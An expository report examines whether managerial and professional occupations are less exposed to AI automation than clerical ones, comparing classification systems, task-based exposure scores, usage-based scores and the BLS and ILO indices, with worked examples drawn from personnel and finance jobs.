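# Whether moving up an occupational hierarchy reduces exposure to automation: evidence on managerial and professional roles

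## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Exposure to automation is the degree to which a technology could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. Economists and statistical agencies estimate it for whole occupations, and most recent estimates concern large language models, the AI systems that read and write text. Many people infer from these estimates that exposure falls as one moves up the occupational hierarchy, the ordering of jobs from clerical and support work through professional work to management. They reason that higher posts depend on judgement, leadership and relationships.

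The bottom of that ordering has some support. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) summarises an index from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) in which clerical jobs are among the most exposed in the world. But digital jobs, many of them professional, are similarly exposed. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compares exposure measures from several studies and finds that better-paid occupations tend to score higher. Pay is not the same as rank, but this finding fits poorly with the claim that the highest-ranked jobs are the safest.

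Three jobs in a personnel office illustrate the claim. The clerk records each employee's address, earnings and absences, explains benefits to staff and processes job applications, according to O*NET OnLine's *Human Resources Assistants, Except Payroll and Timekeeping*. (O*NET is the US government database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of about 900 occupations.) The specialist matches applications to vacancies, recommends people for hiring and advises management on recruitment, according to Virginia Career VIEW's *Human Resources Specialists*. The manager runs the pay and benefits systems, allocates staff, referees disputes and fires people, according to Virginia Career VIEW's *Human Resources Managers*. If the claim is right, AI can take over much of the clerk's work and a fair part of the specialist's, but will leave most of the manager's work unaffected.

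The three lists overlap more than the job titles suggest. All three people interview or select applicants, and both the clerk and the specialist keep employment records. The ranks differ partly in how much of a shared task each person does and in who makes the final decision.

### Three versions of the claim

The broadest version of the claim is that managers, as a group, are less exposed than professionals, and professionals less than clerks. To test this group claim, a researcher averages the exposure scores of the occupations in each group, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. The result depends on how each group is spread across lines of work, such as personnel, finance or health care. Suppose, with invented figures, that every finance job scores 0.6 and every health-care job 0.2, whatever its rank. If 70 per cent of managers work in health care and 30 per cent in finance,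 and the proportions are reversed for professionals, managers average 0.32 and professionals 0.48. Managers are less exposed on average, but moving up within either line of work would not reduce anyone's exposure.

A narrower version of the claim is that exposure falls with rank within a single field, such as personnel or finance. Testing this line-of-work claim requires matched occupations, like the three in the office, scored by one method. The exposure gradient across ranks is the pattern by which scores rise or fall from one rank to the next. It may not slope the same way in every field or at every step. For example, exposure could drop sharply between clerk and specialist and then stay flat, or even rise, between specialist and manager.

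The promotion claim is that an individual specialist who becomes a manager is less exposed to automation than she was before. This is the version that matters to someone planning a career, and it is the hardest to test. An occupation's exposure score describes a typical holder of the job, but a newly promoted manager may keep half of her old tasks. People who are promoted also differ from people who aren't, so comparing today's managers with today's specialists cannot isolate the effect of promotion. Doing so requires records that follow the same people over time. Many promotions also raise only a worker's seniority (experience or grade within an occupation) without changing her occupation.

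### How the official classifications order jobs

Most studies of exposure infer rank from official occupational classifications, which statisticians designed for counting workers. The current International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08) orders its ten major groups by skill, though the numbering looks like a hierarchy because the first four groups are managers, professionals, technicians and clerical support workers. The Maldives Ministry of Finance, in a national classification modelled on ISCO-08, defines skill level as a function of the complexity and range of an occupation's tasks. A second criterion, skill specialization, roughly corresponds to the occupation's field.

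Hunter (2017), in *Options and Possibilities for the Future Revision of the International Standard Classification*, sets out for the ILO the four skill levels used to order occupations in ISCO-08. Clerks are at level 2, technicians at level 3 and professionals at level 4. Managers are split between levels 3 and 4, because hotel, restaurant and shop managers generally need only level 3. Managers as a group therefore do not rank above professionals by skill level, and some rank below them.

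The two main systems classify the office's jobs as follows. The clerk's ISCO-08 entry comes from Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 4416 Personnel Clerks*, the specialist's from World of Taxonomy's *2423 Personnel and Careers Professionals*, and the manager's from R-universe's copy of the ISCO-08 definitions.

| Job | ISCO-08 major group and code | ISCO-08 skill level | US major group |
|---|---|---|---|
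| Personnel clerk | Clerical support workers (4416) | 2 | Office and administrative support |
| Personnel specialist | Professionals (2423) | 4 | Business and financial operations |
| Personnel manager | Managers (1212) | 4 | Management |

O*NET and most American exposure research are based on the US Standard Occupational Classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which chairs the committee that maintains the system, explains in *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* (2024) that it classifies occupations mainly by the work people perform and, in some cases, also by skill, education or training. Management occupations are those in which people mainly plan and direct resources. BLS uses the term "occupation hierarchy" for the nesting of 867 detailed occupations inside 23 major groups, which is unrelated to who reports to whom.

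Both systems therefore sort jobs by the kind and skill of the work, not by authority, except that ISCO-08 distinguishes managers from supervisors partly by their power to decide. Under the ISCO-08 definitions in the R-universe copy, managers and supervisors may both organise other people's work, but managers usually also make decisions about strategy, budgets, and the appointment and dismissal of staff, on which supervisors can only advise. A manager need not hold all three powers; the critical difference is overall responsibility for a unit's operations. Authority does not rank the people within the managers' major group, which includes both chief executives and cleaning services managers.

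Supervisors are the hardest group to rank from these codes. ISCO-08 has six separate categories for supervisors and places all other supervisors with the most skilled workers they supervise, as Hunter notes. The US rules in BLS's *Classification principles* vary by field. In business, technical and other professional groups, supervisors share a code with the people they supervise. In office support and most manual and service work, supervisors get a separate code if they spend at least 80 per cent of their time supervising. So a specialist promoted to lead a small team of specialists may still count as a specialist, while a clerk promoted to supervise other clerks full-time changes occupation. A study that scores exposure by occupation would capture the clerk's promotion but could miss the specialist's.

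Job titles do not solve the problem. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* gives "Human Resources Manager" and "Recruitment Manager" as alternate titles for human resources specialists, whereas ISCO-08 lists recruitment managers among managers.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Most exposure scores use the task-based approach, which Autor and colleagues popularised in 2003. It treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A technology changes the cost or duration of some tasks, and its effect on the job is the sum of its effects on those tasks. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach was an advance because it captures changes within occupations. Autor and colleagues found that between 1960 and 1998 American work shifted away from routine tasks, those that follow rules a programmer can write down, and that this shift happened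 overwhelmingly within occupations and industries. Tracking only the number of people in each occupation would have missed most of it.

The arithmetic is a weighted average. If a job has *n* tasks, each with an exposure score *s* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, the job's exposure is

E = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The example below uses made-up scores and hours for a hypothetical personnel clerk with only three tasks. A widely used scale, which *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) also uses, gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 if the task is not exposed.

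| Task | Score | Clerk A's time | Clerk B's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording employee data | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| Answering questions about benefits | 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| Interviewing applicants | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Exposure of the job | | 0.75 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, the same job would score 0.5. The two clerks share an occupation and a task list, but one is more than twice as exposed as the other. Published scores are assigned by occupation, so both clerks would receive the same score.

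Researchers disagree about which weights to use and whether the choice matters. Some weight tasks by the importance that workers assign to them in O*NET's surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* found that this made almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.9995 between weighted and unweighted occupation scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weighted tasks by working time instead, and the results changed considerably. Under an earlier weighting, 44 per cent of massage therapists' tasks were exposed, but those tasks (treatment plans, records, referrals) fill only 16 per cent of their hours. The two findings are compatible because tasks with similar importance ratings can take different amounts of time. Barbers, for example, rate both cleaning their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but probably spend very different amounts of time on them.

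The choice of weights affects how exposed lower-ranked jobs appear. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues switched to time weights, 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations changed, and the top of the list shifted from clerical work towards analytical roles. Their time shares are estimates that combine O*NET's survey data on how often workers do each task with a language model's judgements about which of two tasks takes longer. The team checked the results against workers in only a handful of occupations.

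A weighted average also treats each task as independent of the others. In the economic theory behind the approach, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe it, a firm assigns each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper, but it needs every task done to make its product. A carmaker that has welded a chassis still has to fit the brakes. Clerk A's score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the office can do without three quarters of a clerk, because someone still has to hold the interviews.

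Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, raise a more basic doubt about whether a list of tasks can capture a job at all, since it leaves out tacit knowledge, trust and the way work flows from one task to the next. They cite a replication in which Yin and colleagues had three recent AI models score occupations with the same rubric. The scores differed most for supervisory roles and for jobs that mix cognitive with physical work. If Lund and colleagues are right about the cause of these differences, the method is least reliable near the top of the hierarchy, where testing the claim most depends on it.

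### From exposure to job loss

Theoretical exposure scores are based on judgements of what the technology could do, while observed exposure scores are based on records of what people use AI for. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (BLS, 2026) combines three theoretical measures with two observed ones to sort American occupations into four bands, from low to very high. The observed measures match chatbot conversations to occupational tasks but don't show who was typing, so a request for help with a job advertisement could come from a personnel specialist or a café owner.

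Whether an employer actually uses the technology is a separate question, called adoption here. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize the usual measures for leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast adoption happens. For example, a model may be able to draft a dismissal letter, but a firm's lawyers may forbid using it for that.

Once a firm has adopted a tool, the tool may do a task in a worker's place, which is automation, or help a worker who still does the task, which is augmentation. The BLS bands do not distinguish the two. The index in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) makes the attempt. It splits each task into three to six subtasks, and for each subtask language models rate the percentage of time AI could save (A), whether AI could complete the work alone (B), and whether a person keeps a durable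 advantage (C). With B and C also expressed as percentages of the task's time, the score is

E = ⅓ [A + B + (100 − C)]

Suppose AI could save 60 per cent of the time on each of two tasks, recording employee data and settling a dispute between colleagues. AI can record the data unaided, and people have no lasting advantage at it, so that task scores (60 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 87. Settling a dispute is a relational task, meaning its result depends on dealing with particular people. If AI cannot do any part of it alone and people keep their advantage throughout, it scores (60 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 20. An index based only on time saved would rate the two tasks equally. A low score for managers can therefore result from little time to be saved, or from a rater's prior belief that people will stay better at managing, and readers cannot tell which from the composite score alone.

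Job loss is even further removed from exposure, and BLS warns that its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or worker replacement. Automation removes tasks from people, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that it can also lower prices, raise demand and create new tasks. The effect on pay depends on which tasks are automated. Pay may rise if AI takes over the simplest part of the specialist's work, because the rest requires more expertise, but it may fall if AI lets a novice do the expert part, because more people can then compete for the job. Augmentation does not guarantee anyone's job either. A specialist who can handle twice as many applications with AI still does the task herself, but a firm with no more vacancies than before may decide that it needs fewer specialists.

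## How exposure scores are built and why they rank managers differently

Researchers can score a personnel manager's exposure by rating the whole job, the wording of its tasks, the abilities it requires, or the time a language model would save on each task. They have tried all four approaches since 2013, and AI companies later added records of what people use their products for. The resulting scores differ for well-paid work, particularly management. Much of the difference arises because the raters answered different questions.

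### Scores from before language models

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford circulated the best-known early score in 2013 and published it in 2017. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the method, Frey and Osborne asked specialists in machine learning whether each of a selection of occupations, taken as a whole, could be automated with technology that existed or was foreseeable within a couple of decades. The specialists could only answer yes or no. Frey and Osborne then trained a classifier, a program that learns a pattern from labelled examples, to predict those answers from O*NET's descriptions of tasks and skills. The classifier produced a score between 0 and 1 for occupations the specialists had not judged.

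Frey and Osborne also named three bottlenecks that they expected to hold automation back: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Social intelligence probably matters most for a manager's score. If specialists believe that machines cannot negotiate or persuade, they will label occupations that depend on those skills as safe. A classifier trained on those labels will also give low scores to other occupations with the same demands. A low score for managers would then result from the specialists' belief, so it could not be evidence that the belief was correct.

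Average scores were highest in two broad groups, office and administrative support, and installation, maintenance and repair. The occupations with the top score of 0.99 included data entry keyers, library technicians, telemarketers, insurance underwriters and tax preparers. The US classification puts underwriters and tax preparers in the same major group as personnel specialists, so even this score did not cleanly separate clerks from the rank above them. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations often close to half the group's average. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that nobody knows how accurately the classifier sorted occupations, and find some of its results surprising, such as the high likelihood of automation for cooks and waiters.

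Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of expert opinion. He searched for AI patents using terms such as "neural network" and extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles. A patent for diagnosing disease, for example, yields the pair "diagnose, disease". He then looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions, scored each task by the overlap, and averaged the task scores for each occupation, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings. The advantages of this method are that patents describe things people have actually invented and that anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it.

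Webb's score depends on the vocabulary of patent titles, which is a drawback because inventors are more likely to patent a way of classifying documents than a way of resolving disputes between colleagues. Part of a manager's work would therefore score low whether or not AI could help with it. The occupations that reached the maximum score of 100 included physicists, astronomers, atmospheric scientists, marine engineers, and the operators of water treatment plants. Among broad groups, business and financial operations, computing, and engineering scored highest, though office support and production workers also had substantial exposure.

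Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities instead of tasks in a score they first published in 2018 and later revised. They began with expert assessments of progress in applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then judged how each application related to the abilities that O*NET lists for occupations, such as oral expression, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. In simplified form, an occupation's score is again a weighted average. It averages how strongly each ability relates to the AI applications, giving more weight to abilities that are more important in the occupation.

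This method favours high scores for office work, as an invented example shows. Suppose the crowd workers give oral expression a relatedness of 0.6 and arm-hand steadiness 0.1. A manager whose job depends 90% on oral expression and 10% on arm-hand steadiness scores 0.55, while an electrician with the opposite mix scores 0.15. But an ability is much broader than a task. The manager uses oral expression to dismiss someone, and her score rises because language models also produce fluent sentences, although no rater considered whether a model could carry out a dismissal.

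Felten, Raj and Seamans gave their five highest scores to genetic counsellors, financial examiners, actuaries, budget analysts and procurement clerks. Business and financial, computing, and education occupations scored highest among the broad groups, and office support and sales scored highest among the less skilled ones. Felten, Raj and Seamans took no position on whether AI would replace people or assist them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite Fossen and Sorgner, who interpret Frey and Osborne's score as potential for automation and Felten, Raj and Seamans's as potential for complementarity, the degree to which AI raises the value of a worker's remaining tasks. If that interpretation is right, the two scores can rank managers differently without conflicting, because managers could be hard to replace but easy for AI to assist.

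### Rating tasks against language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scale of 0, 0.5 and 1 used in the earlier example of the two clerks. Human annotators and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rated 19,265 O*NET tasks from 1,016 occupations by whether the time each one took could be halved with no loss of quality.

The score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a compromise that greatly affects the results. BLS explains that Eloundou and colleagues published versions that count such tasks as zero, as half or in full. People could do about 15 per cent of all tasks in the American economy significantly faster with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with software built on top of the models. The increase depends on tools that the raters mostly had to imagine in 2023.

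Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure generally rises with pay and, weakly, with the amount of preparation a job requires. Occupations that rely on programming and writing scored higher, and those that rely on science and critical thinking scored lower. In the version that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use, the highest-scoring occupations are survey researchers (0.84), interpreters and translators (0.82), public relations specialists (0.81), writers (0.79) and animal scientists (0.78). None of these is a clerical or management occupation. The leading broad groups are the same as under the ability score, and office support again scores high among the less skilled groups.

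Researchers disagree somewhat about what these scores measure. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues count them among the measures of AI's potential to replace human labour. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between technology that displaces workers and technology that assists them, and their question fits that definition. A personnel manager who drafts a policy in half the time is exposed on that task, even if she spends the time saved on a dispute she used to put off.

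Management's rank among the broad occupational groups is unclear even when researchers combine the scores. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rescaled a set of exposure measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. They list business and financial operations, computing, sales and office support, but not management, as the most exposed groups on this average. Later in the same review, when mapping how similar occupational groups are, they name management, office support, and business and finance as the most exposed. Neither list is evidence that managers are clearly the safest group in the office.

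### Why the correlation with pay changed sign

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated each exposure score with the logarithm of median pay across American occupations. A correlation of 1 would mean that exposure rises in an exact straight line with log pay, and −1 that it falls in an exact straight line.

| Score | What raters or programs assessed | Correlation with pay | Most exposed broad groups |
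|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | −0.56 | Office support; installation, maintenance and repair |
| Webb | Wording of tasks, against AI patents | 0.27 | Business and financial; computing; engineering |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities, against AI applications | 0.54 | Business and financial; computing; education |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Time saved on tasks | 0.42 | Business and financial; computing; education |

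(The review's table dates the ability score to 2018, while its text refers to the 2021 revision.)

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the change of sign mainly to the technology. The early scores concerned systems that recognised patterns and made predictions, which mostly automated routine work. Generative AI has since begun to overcome the creative and social bottlenecks, so tasks that Frey and Osborne's specialists thought safe now count as exposed. This explanation fits the difference between Frey and Osborne's score and Eloundou and colleagues' score well. It also means the older score is now best read as a record of what specialists expected in 2013.

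But the dates only partly fit this explanation. Webb's score and the ability score both came out before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and both were already higher for better-paid occupations. The scores also differ because the researchers asked different questions. Frey and Osborne's specialists considered whether a machine could take over a whole occupation, and social demands counted against that. The crowd workers who rated abilities considered only whether AI was related to them, and most abilities used at a desk are related to something AI does. Some of the reversal would probably have appeared even if AI had not improved.

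None of these correlations is strong enough to rank individual jobs. The square of each correlation gives the share of the variation in exposure scores that goes along with variation in pay: about 31 per cent for Frey and Osborne's scores, 29 per cent for the ability scores, 18 per cent for those of Eloundou and colleagues and 7 per cent for Webb's. The relationship may not be a straight line either. Under both Webb's score and that of Eloundou and colleagues, exposure rises with pay over most of the range, then dips slightly among the best-paid occupations. The dip does not necessarily mean that managers are less exposed, because the best-paid occupations include surgeons, who work with their hands, as well as chief executives.

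These correlations are also weak evidence about rank because they cover every occupation, from farm labourer to actuary, and manual workers tend to have both low pay and low exposure to language models. The difference between manual and desk work can therefore produce almost all of a positive correlation, even if there is no consistent pattern among clerks, professionals and managers. The 2023 version of the ILO index, for example, has a correlation of 0.28 with pay, although its five most exposed occupations are all clerical.

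### Scores built from usage records

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, introduced a score based on records of how people use Claude, the family of models made by their employer, Anthropic. They named it "observed exposure", although it also draws on theoretical ratings. They start from O*NET's task lists and keep only the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues scored 0.5 or 1. A remaining task counts as covered if the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Covered tasks that Claude performs automatically get full weight, and those where Claude helps a person get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each takes.

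Here is how the method might work for a personnel manager with three tasks. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical score | Recorded use | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and policies | 40% | 1 | Frequent, as help to a person | 0.5 |
| Planning the staff budget | 30% | 0.5 | Too rare to count | 0 |
| Settling disputes and dismissing staff | 30% | 0 | Excluded by the filter | 0 |
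| Whole job | | 0.55 | | 0.20 |

Her observed score is 0.35 lower than her theoretical one. Of that difference, 0.20 comes from the half weight for augmentation, on a task for which people use Claude all the time, and only 0.15 comes from a lack of use. If managers mostly use AI as an assistant while firms automate data entry outright, managers will look less exposed than clerks even if both use AI equally often. The half weight is sensible in a score meant to indicate the risk of displacement, which is Massenkoff and McCrory's aim, but it means that a low score for managers doesn't show they have little use for AI.

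The filter removes little recorded activity, since only 3 per cent of Claude usage falls on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues scored at zero. It could still matter for relational tasks. If managers began using Claude to prepare for difficult conversations with staff, and the 2023 raters had scored that task at zero, the practice would not raise their exposure score however common it became.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67 per cent, and financial analysts are also among the most exposed. These occupations include both office support and professional work, but Massenkoff and McCrory do not single out any management job in the text. Thirty per cent of workers are in occupations with no measurable coverage, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Workers in the most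 exposed quarter earn 47 per cent more on average than this group, but this is largely a comparison of desk work with manual work.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft instead analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample of all conversations, and half were a sample of those that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A language model classified each conversation using O*NET's 332 "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks and shared between occupations. It did this once for what the user wanted to achieve and once for what Copilot did. For example, someone who asks how to print a document is trying to operate office equipment, while Copilot is explaining how equipment works.

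For the user's goals, the score of occupation *i* is

aᵢ = Σⱼ 1[fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] × cⱼ × sⱼ × wᵢⱼ

An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05 per cent of the activity in the sample. It then adds the product of the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the request (*c*), the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity (*s*), and the activity's importance in the occupation (*w*). For example, an activity with a completion rate of 80 per cent, a moderate or broader scope in half the conversations and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.04. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate a second score from Copilot's own actions, reduce the weight of physical tasks in it, and average the two scores.

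Computing, sales and office support occupations score high on this measure. The scores have a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but only 0.13 with pay. Both correlations give more weight to occupations with more workers, so they are not strictly comparable with those in the table above. Still, such a weak correlation with pay is hard to reconcile with exposure rising or falling steadily as pay increases.

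The broad activities make managers' scores particularly unreliable. Copilot did best at writing, communicating and explaining, all of which managers do, but the method credits an activity to every occupation that includes it, regardless of the user's own occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared chat-log measures with a national survey of American workers and concluded that chat logs assign too many conversations to generic activities found in many occupations. Such activities make up much of a manager's day, so this error could easily inflate managers' scores. The classification of conversations is also imprecise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance, two people classifying the same Copilot conversations reached about 0.51, and the language model's agreement with people was about 0.40.

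Anthropic's researchers give assistance half weight, while Microsoft's give equal weight to the tasks users are trying to do with Copilot's help and the tasks Copilot does itself. The two companies' scores for managers can therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how much managers use AI.

### What the gap between capability and use can mean

Massenkoff and McCrory compare their observed scores with the theoretical scores of Eloundou and colleagues for each broad group of occupations. Computing has a theoretical score of 94 per cent and an observed score of 33 per cent. Office and administrative support has a theoretical score of 90 per cent. They show the remaining comparisons, including the one for management, in a chart but do not state the values in the text. Data entry keyers, who belong to the office support group, have an observed score of 67 per cent, so actual use in that group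 can come fairly close to the theoretical ceiling.

The gap between theoretical and observed exposure may be smaller than it looks. Massenkoff and McCrory's group average of 94 per cent is higher than the 0.84 that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report for the most exposed single occupation, so the two papers must use different versions of the theoretical score. Massenkoff and McCrory describe their figure as the share of tasks that language models could theoretically perform, which suggests that they count tasks scored at 0.5 in full. If so, their theoretical figure is generous compared with the observed one, which gives assistance only half weight.

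Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that use might lag behind capability for reasons such as the limits of the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software, and the need for a person to check the result. One of their examples is authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude for this task. A model could presumably handle the text, but a pharmacy needs authorisation from someone entitled to give it.

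The same low observed score can mean different things for a manager, depending on which of these reasons applies. If AI is little used for her tasks because the law or the firm requires a named person to decide, her position protects her, at least while the rule lasts. If it is little used because her firm has not yet connected a model to its budget software, the protection may end with the next software update. She may also be using another company's product, in which case Claude's records don't include that use.

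Bick and colleagues surveyed workers about their use of generative AI and linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks. Exposure scores accounted for some of the variation in use, but far from all of it. In most occupations and for most tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI at all. People doing nearly identical work therefore differ a good deal in whether they use it, and a single score for personnel managers will describe many of them badly.

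The upper limit set by the theoretical figure can also rise as AI improves. Eloundou and colleagues' raters scored tasks with the models available in 2023 in mind, and AI has improved greatly since. Tasks they scored at zero may no longer deserve that score, which matters most for occupations whose scores were low because of what raters thought models could not do.

Observed exposure seems to capture something that the theoretical ratings miss. Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found what they call a slight relationship, with projected growth 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The theoretical score on its own showed no such relationship. This support is modest because the comparison uses forecasts rather than actual changes in employment.

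### The government's combined categories

In August 2026, BLS published exposure categories for 831 occupations, based on three theoretical scores and two observed ones. The theoretical scores are the ability score of Felten, Raj and Seamans, the task ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, and a related set by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had the older model GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same task scale. The observed scores come from Anthropic and Microsoft. BLS left out the scores by Frey and Osborne and by Webb.

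Because the five scores use different units, BLS converted each one into a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that score strictly lower. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the midpoint of the two observed ranks. Finally, it used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar values on these two numbers into the four categories, from low to very high.

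In an invented example, a management occupation ranks at the 90th percentile on the ability score, the 62nd on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and the 58th on those by Eisfeldt and colleagues. Its theoretical median is 62, and would still be 62 if the ability score had put it at the 70th percentile or the 99th. If Anthropic's score places it at the 30th percentile and Microsoft's at the 70th, its observed value is 50, although neither source put it near the middle. The method protects the categories from a single odd score, but it also hides the kind of disagreement that is common for managers.

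The five sources are also not fully independent, because three of them rely on the same definition of an exposed task. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the scale devised by Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic's researchers used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings as a filter. If that definition understates or overstates how exposed managers' work is, all three sources will share the error.

Missing data are a smaller concern. BLS had to estimate 211 of 4,155 values, affecting 75 occupations, using each occupation's other scores and its major group. This pulls those occupations towards the typical value for their group, which makes the groups look slightly more uniform than they are. The categories are also relative, so a job can drop from "very high" to "high" because other jobs become more exposed, even if what AI can do for it hasn't changed.

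TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that 206 of the 831 occupations, about a quarter, are in the very high category. They include customer service representatives, who count as office support, and web developers. The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026) adds software developers, data scientists, management analysts, accountants and auditors. It also lists human resources specialists (the US title for the personnel specialist described earlier), whose rating it attributes to tasks such as screening résumés and sorting applicants. Financial managers are also in the very high category.

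Physician assistants and optometrists are in the low exposure category, while financial managers are in the highest, along with customer service representatives. Some management occupations are therefore more exposed than some professional ones. In these cases, exposure differs more by line of work than by rank. These few examples cannot show how managers, professionals and clerks as groups are spread over the four categories.

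## Clerks, professionals and managers in the same line of work

The ILO's 2025 index, which covers 427 ISCO-08 occupations, allows a direct test of the line-of-work claim because it scores clerks, professionals and managers in the same fields by one method. Exposure scores fall steeply with rank in office fields such as personnel and finance, but rise with rank in health care, schools and restaurants.

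### How the ILO built its index

The ILO made the index with NASK, a Polish state research institute (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and Jobs*). They sampled 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks in Poland's national classification, which lists roughly ten times as many tasks as ISCO-08. They then surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland, who used a slider to rate tasks by how far generative AI could automate them, from 0 (no potential) to 100 (full potential). The published scores run from 0 to 1.

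Each person rated 35 tasks from their own major group, so managers rated managers' tasks and clerks rated clerks' tasks. This was meant to draw on people's knowledge of their own kind of work, but for 91.5 per cent of the tasks, respondents did not report doing anything similar in their own jobs. Half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and frequent users tended to give higher scores.

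The design also makes ranks hard to compare. Gmyrek and colleagues warn that the survey ratings are comparable only within a major group, since a clerk's 60 and a manager's 60 may not mean the same thing. About 55 per cent of the managers surveyed expected AI to have a moderate or significant impact on their field within five years, compared with 44 per cent of clerks. But clerks were more inclined to think that AI could replace them in their own jobs.

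Labour market specialists from the ILO, NASK and the Polish labour ministry then partly addressed the problem by reviewing 608 of the tasks, drawn from every major group. They could change any score they disagreed with, and they consistently lowered the scores of manual jobs and raised many of those in clerical and professional work. For example, they cut the workers' score for welding from 0.43 to 0.05 and raised the score for keeping records of children's classes from 0.16 to 0.43. A good deal of the difference between desk work and manual work in the final index therefore comes from the experts' changes.

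The team then used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, to reconcile the workers' and experts' scores for each task. Each model proposed a score with written reasons, and the team averaged the two proposals. The record-keeping task ended up at 0.30. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.96 overall and above 0.9 within every major group except managers, the group at the top of the supposed order. The same two models estimated scores for the 2,253 tasks that the experts had not reviewed, using reviewed tasks with similar wording as a guide.

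The team then had a language model predict scores for all 3,265 tasks in ISCO-08. For each task, the team gave the model the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks from the Polish sample, plus the 30 most similar in meaning. When the team tested the model on tasks it had held back, the predictions were off by about 0.05 on average for tasks that the experts had reviewed and 0.07 for the others. The team measured these errors against its own reconciled scores, so they show that the method is consistent but not that the scores are correct. People then rechecked 364 tasks whose scores had moved by more than a quarter since the ILO's first index in 2023.

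An occupation's score is the plain average of its task scores and measures theoretical exposure. The raters were asked about automation, unlike those for the American task ratings, who were asked about time saved.

### Where exposure falls with rank

The table sets out some matched occupations, with their scores from Gmyrek and colleagues.

| Line of work | Starting job | Next job | Management job |
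|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | Personnel clerks, 0.60 | Personnel professionals, 0.45 | Human resource managers, 0.36 |
| Finance | Bookkeeping clerks, 0.64 | Accountants, 0.51 | Finance managers, 0.37 |
| Software | | Software developers, 0.53 | ICT service managers, 0.44 |
| Marketing | | Marketing professionals, 0.55 | Sales and marketing managers, 0.41 |
| Health care | Nurses, 0.25 | General doctors, 0.29 | Health service managers, 0.36 |
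| Schools | | Primary teachers, 0.26 | Education managers, 0.36 |
| Restaurants | Waiters, 0.28 | | Restaurant managers, 0.36 |
| Construction | Bricklayers, 0.09 | Construction supervisors, 0.28 | Construction managers, 0.34 |

In personnel and finance, exposure falls at both steps up the hierarchy. The personnel specialist scores 0.15 less than the clerk, and the manager 0.09 less than the specialist. In finance, the two drops are 0.13 and 0.14. But even the less exposed office jobs have fairly high exposure compared with work in general. Human resource managers score higher than about two thirds of all occupations in the index, most of which involve manual work.

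Financial analysts are an exception. They are professionals, two ISCO-08 skill levels above bookkeeping clerks, but they score 0.62, almost the same as the clerks and far above accountants. Singulariki's *The GenAI exposure gradient*, a web page that reproduces the ILO's task data, lists presenting oral and written reports on economic trends, companies and industries among their tasks. This work takes a degree, but it consists of turning data into documents, which language models do well. Securities dealers (0.63) and loan officers (0.60) rank between clerks and professionals and are about as exposed as the clerks.

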